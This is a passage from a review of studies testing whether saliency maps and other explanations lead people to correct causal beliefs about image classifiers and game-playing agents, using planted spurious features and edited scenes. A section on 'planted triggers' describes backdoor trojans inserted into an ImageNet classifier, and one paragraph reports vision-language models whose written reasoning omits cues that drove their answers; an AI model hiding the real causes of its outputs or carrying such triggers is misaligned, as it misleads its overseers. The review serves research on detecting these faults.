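| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 15 points to a slight gain. The maps seem to stop being useful for this task somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap. But every group saw heat maps, so it's unclear whether the worst ones contained too little information or misled people.

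The average of 69% doesn't describe a typical participant. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. So less accurate maps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse. More than half of those with fully correct maps still fell short of 16. Some curves may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, because the zigzag could partly hide the peak or valley.

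Of the 23 people who predicted well, twelve named peaks and valleys, nine named a wrong pattern, and two named none. Someone guessing would get 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts, so the nine had almost certainly learned something that let them predict the AI, but it was not the pattern they wrote down.

Participants may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, or they may have held a wrong belief that led to the right predictions. Suppose a participant thought that the AI checked whether the curve was rising or falling at the start of the highlighted region. Peaks begin with a rise and valleys with a fall, so this participant would predict well. The mistake would only show on a different kind of curve, such as one that rises and then stays level. With one written answer per person, Baer and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities. Marking the answers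 also took some judgement, and the two markers initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. Of the 17 people in the 85% overlap group who named the right pattern, nine predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. Some may have known the rule but applied it to the wrong part of the curve because the heat map was slightly off. Others may have mentioned peaks without understanding their role, since even a brief mention could count as correct. About one in nine of all participants described the heat map but not the curve, for instance by saying that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

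Asking people whether they understood the AI would have revealed little of this. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where predictions were close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct maps, and only weakly to moderately.

These numbers come from simulated decisions, a simple rule and one kind of error in the map, so they do not establish thresholds for photographs. Real maps may be wrong in other ways, such as highlighting several regions when only one matters. But nine participants are enough to show that a person can predict a model well and still give the wrong reason for its behaviour, so a high score in forward simulation does not show that someone's causal belief is correct.

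### Asking for the belief as well

To find out whether an explanation gives people correct causal beliefs, researchers need to ask for those beliefs and score them separately from the predictions, because the two scores can differ. In the horse and cat experiment, maps strongly changed the features people named but barely improved their predictions. In the model selection task of Im and colleagues, the oracle made people more likely to describe an important difference between the models but did not significantly improve their choices.

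Some recent studies of newer vision models collect both predictions and descriptions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tests features of models such as DINOv3 and SigLIP. In one condition, participants click where they expect a feature to appear in a new image, and in another they describe the feature in their own words. Because the two tasks are in separate conditions, the study is less suited to finding people who click correctly but give the wrong description.

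*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked its 21 initial participants to explain two features from a vision model in words and to predict how strongly each would activate across ten images, five strongly activating and five random. One feature responds to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Even with only two features, this took participants 25 minutes on average, which suggests that checking many features this way would take a lot of time.

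Scoring a written belief is harder than scoring a prediction. Baer and colleagues could mark their participants' answers because they had made up the rule themselves, but nobody has such a rule for an ordinary network. Researchers could give the written explanation to someone who has not seen the pictures and test whether that person can use it to predict what the model does. This would test the content of the explanation rather than its author's unspoken skill, provided that rival explanations led to different predictions for the test photographs.

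## Experiments in which the true cause is planted

Baer and colleagues could mark a written explanation right or wrong because they had invented the AI's rule. Researchers can also know the right answer for a real network if they plant a cause by training the network to depend on a feature they have chosen. They then show people pictures of the network's behaviour, without naming the feature, and count how many identify it.

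### How the design works

Experimenters usually plant a spurious feature, one that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but irrelevant to the task. For example, they might add a hospital's tag to the X-rays of one age group, so that a network meant to estimate bone age can recognise that group by the tag.

Skewed training data doesn't guarantee that the network uses the feature, as Goyal and colleagues showed with coloured bars, so experimenters have to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, do this with a spurious score:

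$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\left[f(x^{+}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image without the feature, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the feature added, $f$ gives the model's answer, and $j$ is the class that the feature accompanied in training. The score is the share of images for which adding the feature switches the model's answer to $j$. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a planted feature, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every feature and class.

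Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, suggest checking text classifiers less directly, by seeing whether the model does much worse on the original data than a model trained on that data. They also want planted features to look natural. Earlier researchers had inserted the word "text" into positive sentences about films and "video" into negative ones, which broke the grammar and made the planted words easy to notice. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative training example that contained the word "movie". The remaining sentences were all genuine, but the model retrained on them was right on only 47.5% of test sentences containing "movie", about the same as chance.

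The experiment also needs a group of people who see the model's answers without an explanation, and a clean model that doesn't use the feature. Suppose 80% of viewers name snow when a model relies on snow, but 70% also name it when the model doesn't. Most viewers of the first model are right, but their answers hardly help to tell the two models apart. By the standard of causal support, an answer of "snow" should raise the odds that the model relies on snow by a factor of only 80/70, or about 1.14.

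### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran an early version of this experiment for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

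The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again:

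| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment lacked both controls. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same ten photographs again. Without a clean model, we also can't tell how many students would have blamed snow if the map had highlighted it by mistake. The evidence for the planted cause was also indirect. The paper describes no test in which the researchers added or removed snow, so the model may have been responding to a light patch at the bottom of the photograph, whether or not it was snow.

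The same paper did include a model trained on cleaned data, in an experiment on text. Two classifiers sorted messages about Christianity and atheism. One was trained on messages with giveaway headers and author names, and the other on messages from which the researchers had removed many of these. The first scored higher on ordinary test messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who compared the explanations side by side were good at picking the classifier trained on cleaned data. Comparing two models is easier than judging one, because people can focus on where the explanations differ.

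Colin and colleagues' later husky and wolf experiment did include a group without maps, and Grad-CAM maps clearly helped participants predict the classifier's answers. But the participants did not have to name the cause.

### Judging whether a model is fit for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, also used backgrounds as the planted cause. They trained a network on birds in front of skies and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. When they then showed it skies and bamboo without any animals, it still gave the animal that went with the background 97% of the time. Saliency maps also gave weight to the background, so a viewer could have used them to find the planted cause.

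To see whether people would use it, the researchers recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience of machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether each model was ready for sale. One model was normal. Another had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a highway for pugs. The average ratings depended on the type of map:

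| Map | Normal model | Model trained on planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of map, participants were clearly more doubtful about the defective model than the normal one, but with Integrated Gradients they rated it about as highly. For all three kinds, most participants said the defective model's map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model. They were more firmly against a model trained on random labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. The reason they mostly gave was its wrong breed names, which can be spotted without a saliency map.

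It is hard to tell how much the maps contributed, because every participant saw some kind of map. People judging the defective model also saw dogs on the planted backgrounds, and these odd photographs alone could have made them suspicious. Whether people judge a model ready for sale is also a poor measure of what they believe about causes. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that participants in their pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

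### Features that nobody suspects

In the successful examples, people often already suspected the feature or saw images that contained it. An engineer who receives a finished model may not know that some of the training X-rays carried a hospital tag, and may inspect only X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with three planted features: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

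They compared maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which two unrelated natural images score below 0.005 and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. For gradient maps of the hand X-rays with a planted tag, the results were:

| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 |
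| Spurious and normal models' maps of the same tagged image | 0.51 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 |

The map highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But the normal model's map resembled the ideal map almost as much as the spurious model's did, although the normal model didn't rely on the tag. An engineer who saw either map could easily conclude that the model relied on the tag. With the blurred background, the similarity between the spurious model's map and the ideal one was only 0.21, so the map would be little help even to someone who suspected blur.

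The researchers conclude that maps of untagged images would not alert anyone to the problem. Their results leave some room for doubt, since they describe scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. But a measurable difference between two models' maps would be of limited use to an engineer who has only one model and an X-ray with no tag for a map to highlight.

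Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers in the same way as before. About half had trained a model themselves. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and told the other nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a list of the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the model's answers. The median ratings were:

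| Display | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people did not reject it. The list of training images lowered the normal model's rating by the same amount. Only people with both a warning and TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median rating below 3. TCAV has an advantage here because it scores concepts by name, but it can score the tag only if someone thinks to test it. When the researchers compared scores for ordinary concepts only, they could not tell the spurious model from the normal one.

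### Heat on a feature the model doesn't need

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked closely at the false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark did not help tell the animals apart. The third had no watermarks.

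The networks in the first group had learned to use the watermark. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.92 on test data with the same skew but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers then added watermarks to test images and computed saliency maps with five methods. One was the method that produced the heatmap of the copyright tag on the horse photograph, and they used it with the same settings.

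In all three groups, pixels under the watermark received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of those pixels, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned from skewed or balanced watermarks explained only 2% or 3%. The maps therefore gave almost no indication of which networks used the watermark as a clue. Clark and colleagues think that the methods mainly respond to conspicuous parts of an image. When they reversed the encoding of colours, so that bright pixels had low values, some methods gave the watermark less importance.

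Some of the highlighting may still have reflected a real effect of the watermark. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the unfamiliar mark probably affected them. Networks trained on balanced watermarks may have been subtracting the mark from the picture underneath, as with the haze in the earlier hull example. It would be false in either case to say that the network recognises dogs by the watermark. The heatmap of the horse photograph was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because it might have highlighted the tag even if the network didn't use the tag to recognise horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion still holds because they also tested it by editing the images.

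### Synthetic animals

Sixt and colleagues avoided the problem of people's expectations by inventing two animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Both consist of eight blocks, and the main difference is that one pair of legs is shifted inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. In ambiguous images, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. They also made clear examples of Stretchy rounder, although roundness added no information in the ambiguous ones.

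Because a program draws the animals, the researchers could change one attribute and leave everything else alone. This let them measure what their network had learned by counting how often a change flipped its answer. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently an attribute pushed the network's score in one direction.

In the main experiment, 240 crowd workers with academic degrees watched tutorial videos and then studied one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 images, sorted into columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The second showed counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed in whatever way would alter the network's answer. The third showed concepts that a program had extracted from the network, each illustrated by images with highlighted regions. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant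 to the network. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers analysed 192 responses:

| Attribute | Right answer | Answers flipped | Consistency | Correct, image grid | Correct, counterfactuals | Correct, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | relevant | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
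| Background | irrelevant | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 3.5–3.6% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All | | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the plain grid overall. They helped people find the legs and the colour, but made them worse at dismissing the background, because the counterfactual images also changed the background very slightly. Twenty-one people mentioned this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. The background and posture served as a check for false alarms within a single model.

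People who saw the extracted concepts did far worse than the 60% they would have got by answering "relevant" every time. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't show whether its colour, shape or legs mattered. Many participants also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time. A similar all-or-nothing assumption misled people who saw other displays. Some dismissed colour because they had seen blue animals of both kinds, even though colour did make one kind more likely.

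Even when the cause is planted, experimenters must decide what counts as the network depending on a feature, so the right answers are less clear-cut than the scoring implies. Changing the posture flipped the network's answer almost as often as changing the block shape did. Sixt and colleagues treat posture as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, but someone who called it relevant would not be entirely wrong.

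The plain grid is a strong baseline, but other methods could still improve on it. *Two4Two* (2021) describes an earlier pilot with 30 people, in which 43% found a planted colour bias and 47% found a planted rotation bias by looking at example images.

### Planted triggers

A saliency map can only highlight what is in the image, so it can't reveal a feature that the viewer's images lack. Feature visualisations don't have this limit, because an optimiser creates them from scratch. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether feature visualisations and similar methods could reveal a trojan, a hidden behaviour in which a certain trigger makes a network give a chosen wrong answer.

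The researchers planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small fraction of its training images. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier label an image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced the label "cicada". In tests on other images, the patches worked 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100% and the objects 31% to 43%.

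The study had 1,000 participants. For each of nine methods, a separate group of 100 people saw the images it produced for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best methods, but no method got them above 50% on average, and none helped them find the styles. People scored highest when they saw the images from all the methods, though not by a statistically significant margin.

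Small technical choices had a large effect. Visualising the output unit for the wrong answer was among the best methods when a small network generated the pixels, and among the worst when the optimiser adjusted the image's frequencies directly. Visualising inner units helped less than visualising the output unit, possibly because no single inner unit represents the trigger. This is a problem for attempts to understand a classifier by examining its units one at a time.

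The survey was in one way easier than real debugging, since participants knew there was a trigger and had the answer in front of them. It also didn't include a network without a trojan, so it can't show how often people would "recognise" a fork in images from one. Casper and colleagues separately tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

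### Recent models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still plant causes, but mostly to test methods instead of people. *ICON decomposition* (2026) plants a microscope artefact in images of skin lesions at several strengths and measures how much each network relies on it. A clean network also represented the artefact in its early layers, because the artefact was in the test images. Finding a feature inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network's answers depend on it.

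*DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 crowd workers to rate how well generated images, meant to explain what a classifier responds to, matched the classifier's attention. The study used features already catalogued as spurious in an existing dataset. Such ratings can't show whether the workers would have discovered the features themselves.

Vision-language models take in images and answer in text, and many also write out their reasoning, which offers another kind of explanation. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) tests this reasoning by planting cues in the questions instead of the training data. The cues include whether the answer is on the left or right and how thick a box around an object is. Both affected the models' answers, but the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned them, so someone who relied on it would have little chance of finding the real cause.

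*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method for looking inside such models. After testing it on synthetic data, the paper applies it to a model asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. According to the method, the model used a concept labelled "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and other medical equipment. This is a plausible shortcut, since doctors attach such equipment to people they already think are ill. There seems to be no study in which people look for a planted cause in a vision-language model, so it is unknown whether a viewer would find such a shortcut without being told.

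### Whether planted causes are too easy

One objection to these experiments is that planted causes are cleaner and stronger than natural ones. A classifier that labels almost everything with a smiley face a bullfrog has one simple flaw, whereas an ordinary classifier may rely a little on water, a little on the horizon and somewhat more on a ship's hull. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and may be much easier to find than real faults.

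Sixt and colleagues reply that a method which does badly on their synthetic animals would probably also do badly on real photographs that pose the same difficulty, such as a colour and a shape in the same place. This is a good argument when the planted cause is easier to find than a real one in every relevant way, so we learn more from failures than from successes. In the husky and wolf experiment, people could find a background that determined nearly every answer, but they might not find one that matters in one photograph out of ten.

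But planted causes can also be harder to find than natural ones. Few people would guess that a model labels an image "cicada" because it contains a fork, while "wolf because of the snow" makes sense once someone thinks of it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their test should count against a method. People may also fail because of the display or the instructions, in which case they might succeed if the same information were presented better.

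Varying the strength of the planted cause would help settle this. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which studies ways of training networks with explanations, builds images of clothing in which a shortcut goes with the right class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, along with a clean version. Researchers could show people explanations of networks trained on these images and measure how strong a dependence has to be before most viewers notice it.

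Experimenters would also have to choose the images without using their knowledge of the planted cause. Idahl and colleagues point out that experimenters often show people only examples that contain the planted feature, which nobody could do with an unknown fault. In their film data, "movie" appeared in fewer than 3.3% of the examples. Someone inspecting 20 random examples would have about an even chance of never seeing the word, in which case no explanation of those examples could highlight it.

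## Testing a belief by changing the scene or the image

Nobody planted the causes of an ordinary model's behaviour, so a belief about them can't be checked against a known answer. Someone who holds the belief can still test it by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the model responds as predicted. Video games are a good place to start because a program draws each frame from a list of facts, such as where the ball is and which bricks are left. If an experimenter changes one of these facts, the program draws a new frame that looks as natural as the old one.

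### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues, whose survey found further experiments behind only three of 46 claims about game-playing agents, turned this idea into a method:

1. Restate the claim in a fixed form: concept X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, which results in behaviour B.
2. Change the state of the game so that X moves or changes but keeps its meaning.
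3. Let the game draw the new frame, compute a saliency map for it, and average the heat in a box around X.
4. Compare the result with what the claim predicts. If the agent has learned to recognise X, then X should be about as salient as before.

They used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games that lets an experimenter set every detail of the state. They also sorted interventions into three kinds by what else changes along with the pixels:

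| Kind of intervention | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes too | Moving the player's character somewhere else |

A fat-handed intervention changes more than the experimenter intended, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. In Breakout, sliding the bricks sideways preserves the tunnel (the gap in the bricks) but changes its distance from the ball. That change doesn't matter if the claim is that the agent recognises tunnels, but it does if the claim is about how the agent steers the ball from its current position.

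Saliency methods that blur or mask part of a frame mostly produce distortions, and the model may be responding to the altered patch itself, as with darkened photographs. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) defend masking for photographs in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. They argue that a partly covered photograph is a valid input because covering one part of a picture doesn't change the rest. Their program looks for a very small set of pixels that is enough to keep a classifier's answer when everything else is masked. The sets it finds average 3% to 5% of the image.

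That is reasonable if the belief is about one output, but the result can be very narrow. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird was enough for the label "ladybug". Uncovering a few more pixels of the same photograph changed the label to "newt". So a patch of water that gets the label "boat" on its own may not push the classifier towards "boat" in a complete photograph.

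### Three claims about Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues' method records a new saliency map, not what the agent does. If the saliency on a tunnel disappears when the tunnel moves, we learn that saliency is not a dependable sign of tunnels. To learn whether the agent aims at tunnels, we have to watch where it sends the ball.

The Breakout study tested the claim that the agent recognises a half-finished tunnel and aims at it, but measured only the saliency map. When the researchers slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient if it moved left and more salient if it moved right. Since the paddle had been on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. The original saliency pattern still did not reappear around the tunnel.

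Atrey and colleagues conclude that location is a confounder, because the heat that appeared when the tunnel formed also depended on where on the screen the tunnel was. The agent may have learned about tunnels only on the side where it usually dug them, or it may also aim at tunnels on the left without the map showing it. Counting how often the ball enters a tunnel on each side would help to settle this, but the study did not do so.

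The other two studies used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result, and an agent could in principle memorise a route and use the score to tell where it is. The claim was that the agent uses the score as a guide and therefore follows similar paths from game to game.

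The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded both the heat on it and the reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For the object maps, which mask one object at a time, the results were:

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
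| Fixed for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

In the paper's text, all but one of these correlations are described as insignificant, but in its table of p-values, all but the fixed score's are significant by the usual test. The correlations are weak in any case, since even 0.274 means that the change in saliency accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the change in reward. Some of that may come from how the researchers handled early deaths. They carried the agent's last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, which could make the two measures move together.

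The map was therefore a poor guide to how well the agent was playing. The study also measured reward, which all four changes affected, typically because the agent died early. This supports part of the claim, that the displayed score influences how the agent plays, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the score to guide its route. A score that starts at 3,000 and counts down never occurs in normal play, so the strange digits may have disrupted the network. Changing an equally large and noticeable part of the screen that has no bearing on the route would have tested this.

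The third claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them, because enemies near the player had seemed more salient. The researchers again measured only the map. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the slopes relating each enemy's saliency to its distance were tiny in the object maps, ranging from −0.008 to 0.004 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the slopes ranged from −0.033 to 0.013, and none was statistically significant.

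The maps made by blurring are more interesting. In ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were near, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, only one of the five slopes was significant. Distance therefore probably had little effect of its own, and something else that varies with it may explain the weak pattern in ordinary play. (The experiment also had fewer measurements for most of the enemies, so it could have missed a small effect.)

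None of this shows whether the agent avoids nearby enemies. It could avoid them very well even if its saliency maps looked the same at every distance. The experimenters had already moved the enemies, so to test this they only needed to record whether the agent turned away.

### Recording what the agent does

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) shows why a belief drawn from saliency maps should be tested against an agent's actions. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paper describes an agent that played well but had learned to place its own paddle by looking at its opponent's. Its saliency maps looked sensible and highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that it followed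 the ball. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agent could not catch the ball.

The opponent's paddle was salient on the map and did matter, but the map didn't show that the agent was using the paddle to work out where the ball was. Greydanus and colleagues came close to this explanation in 2017, when they suggested from the maps of a different Pong agent that it had "overfit to the particular opponent". This suggestion was one of the untested claims covered by Atrey and colleagues' survey.

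Hiding the opponent's paddle produces frames the agent has never seen, so the agent might play worse because the frames are unfamiliar rather than because it relies on the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. Each frame then looks ordinary, and the ball moves as before, but the opponent's vertical position no longer matches the ball's. An agent that follows the ball should play as well as before. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that changing the opponent's behaviour also makes agents trained on the game play worse.

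Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to more than 200 variations of over 30 Atari games, made by overwriting values in the game's memory. Many should make the game easier. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a road, and in one variation all the cars stand still. To check that the changes had not made the games harder, the researchers asked about 130 people to practise a game and then play the original and changed versions. In 13 of the 15 games tested, people scored higher in the changed version, but they always played it last, so practice may have helped.

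The deep agents mostly got worse, and even the most robust one lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Such a drop shows that an agent depended on something the variation changed, but it doesn't identify what. The Freeway agent may have relied on the cars' movement to time its steps, or it may never have learned what to do next to a stationary car. To test one belief against another, the experimenter needs a variation for which the two beliefs imply different behaviour, like the opponent in Pong that stands still.

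### The tag on the horse photographs

A photograph has no game state, so experimenters have to edit the image itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the copyright tags on horse photographs. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Hiding the face removed the suspected cue without changing the question, and removing a copyright tag does much the same for a classifier.

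Their pictures of a horse and a sports car, each with and without the tag, cover every combination of subject and tag. The Fisher vector classifier detected a horse in both pictures with the tag and in neither without it. The deep network still recognised the horse without the tag, so removing it had not made the horse unrecognisable. The two classifiers had almost the same average precision on horses, about 80% and 82%, so nobody would have discovered the difference from those figures.

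A control edit, such as different text of the same size in the same corner, would have shown whether the tag's wording matters or only its contrast and position. Position could matter because the Fisher vector classifier summarises the whole image and also seven smaller areas separately, so a tag in the bottom left corner could count for more than the same tag in the top right. Moving the tag would test that. The paper shows these edits only on single examples, so we can't tell from them how often removing a tag changes the classifier's answer.

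Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a cue outside the photograph itself. Their deep network needed square images, so they had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. Around photographs of aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue bands. The researchers overlooked the bands when they inspected heat maps one at a time, and noticed them only after a program grouped similar heat maps. Filling the space in a different way strongly affected the network's output. This is unusually clean evidence because the photograph itself stayed the same.

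### Designing a test for photographs

Someone who believes that water raises a classifier's boat score could test this by cutting boats out of photographs and making four versions of each scene: a boat on water, a boat on land, water without a boat and land without a boat. The invented classifier that uses water would give higher scores to the versions with water, whether or not they contained a boat.

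The pictures without boats are necessary to test the belief that water counts as evidence for a boat. Another classifier might score 0.9 for a boat on water, 0.5 for a boat on land and 0.1 for anything else. Removing the water from under a boat would lower its score by the same 0.4, but water alone would not raise it. The belief would be false for that classifier, and only the pictures without boats would show this.

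Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and mismatched lighting, which can lower the score too. The experimenter therefore needs a control edit that is as large and as noticeable but shouldn't matter if the belief is true. For example, they can replace the water with water from another photograph. If the editing itself costs 0.1, the two invented classifiers would give these scores:

| Version of a boat photograph | Classifier that uses water | Classifier that ignores water |
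|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Water replaced with other water | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Water replaced with land | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Compared with the original, replacing the water with land lowers the scores by 0.5 and 0.1, so both classifiers appear to use water. Compared with the control edit, the drops are 0.4 and 0, which are the correct values. Over $n$ photographs, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{\text{other water}}) - f(x_i^{\text{land}})\right]$$

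where $f$ is the boat score and $x_i$ is the $i$-th photograph in the version named above it.

The average matters because the effect varies between photographs. If the standard deviation is 0.3 and the average drop is 0.4, a single photograph could easily show a drop of 0.1 or 0.7. With 100 photographs, the standard error of the average is 0.03.

The experimenter should also write down the predicted direction before running the model, for instance that swapping in land will lower the score by at least 0.2 more than swapping in other water. Otherwise, they may count any change as confirmation. With the synthetic animals Peeky and Stretchy, someone who had predicted only that posture "matters" could have claimed success, although the effect of posture had no consistent direction.

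Some edits are fat-handed however carefully one makes them, meaning that they change more than the feature being tested. Moving a boat from water to land exposes the part of its hull that the water hid, so a realistic edit has to change the boat as well as the background. If the experimenter leaves the hull cut off at the waterline, the boat looks sunk into the ground. Trying both versions would at least show whether the choice affects the result. Image generators can make such edits look more natural, but they may also make unrequested changes.

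### Swapping backgrounds in thousands of photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a test much like this on nine broad classes, including dogs, birds and vehicles, with 450 test photographs of each. A program cut out the main object, and the researchers removed the worst cut-outs by hand. They then pasted each object onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class (the control edit) or from a class picked at random. The table shows the accuracy of two networks with the same design, ResNet-50, but different training data:

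| Test photographs | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Random backgrounds lower the ImageNet network's accuracy by 20 percentage points, but only 6 of those points are due to the background's class. The other 14 are lost even in the control edit, where the new background comes from the right class. For the other network, the background's class accounts for 14 of about 21 points. The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary photographs and lose similar amounts on random backgrounds, but the second depends on the background's class more than twice as much.

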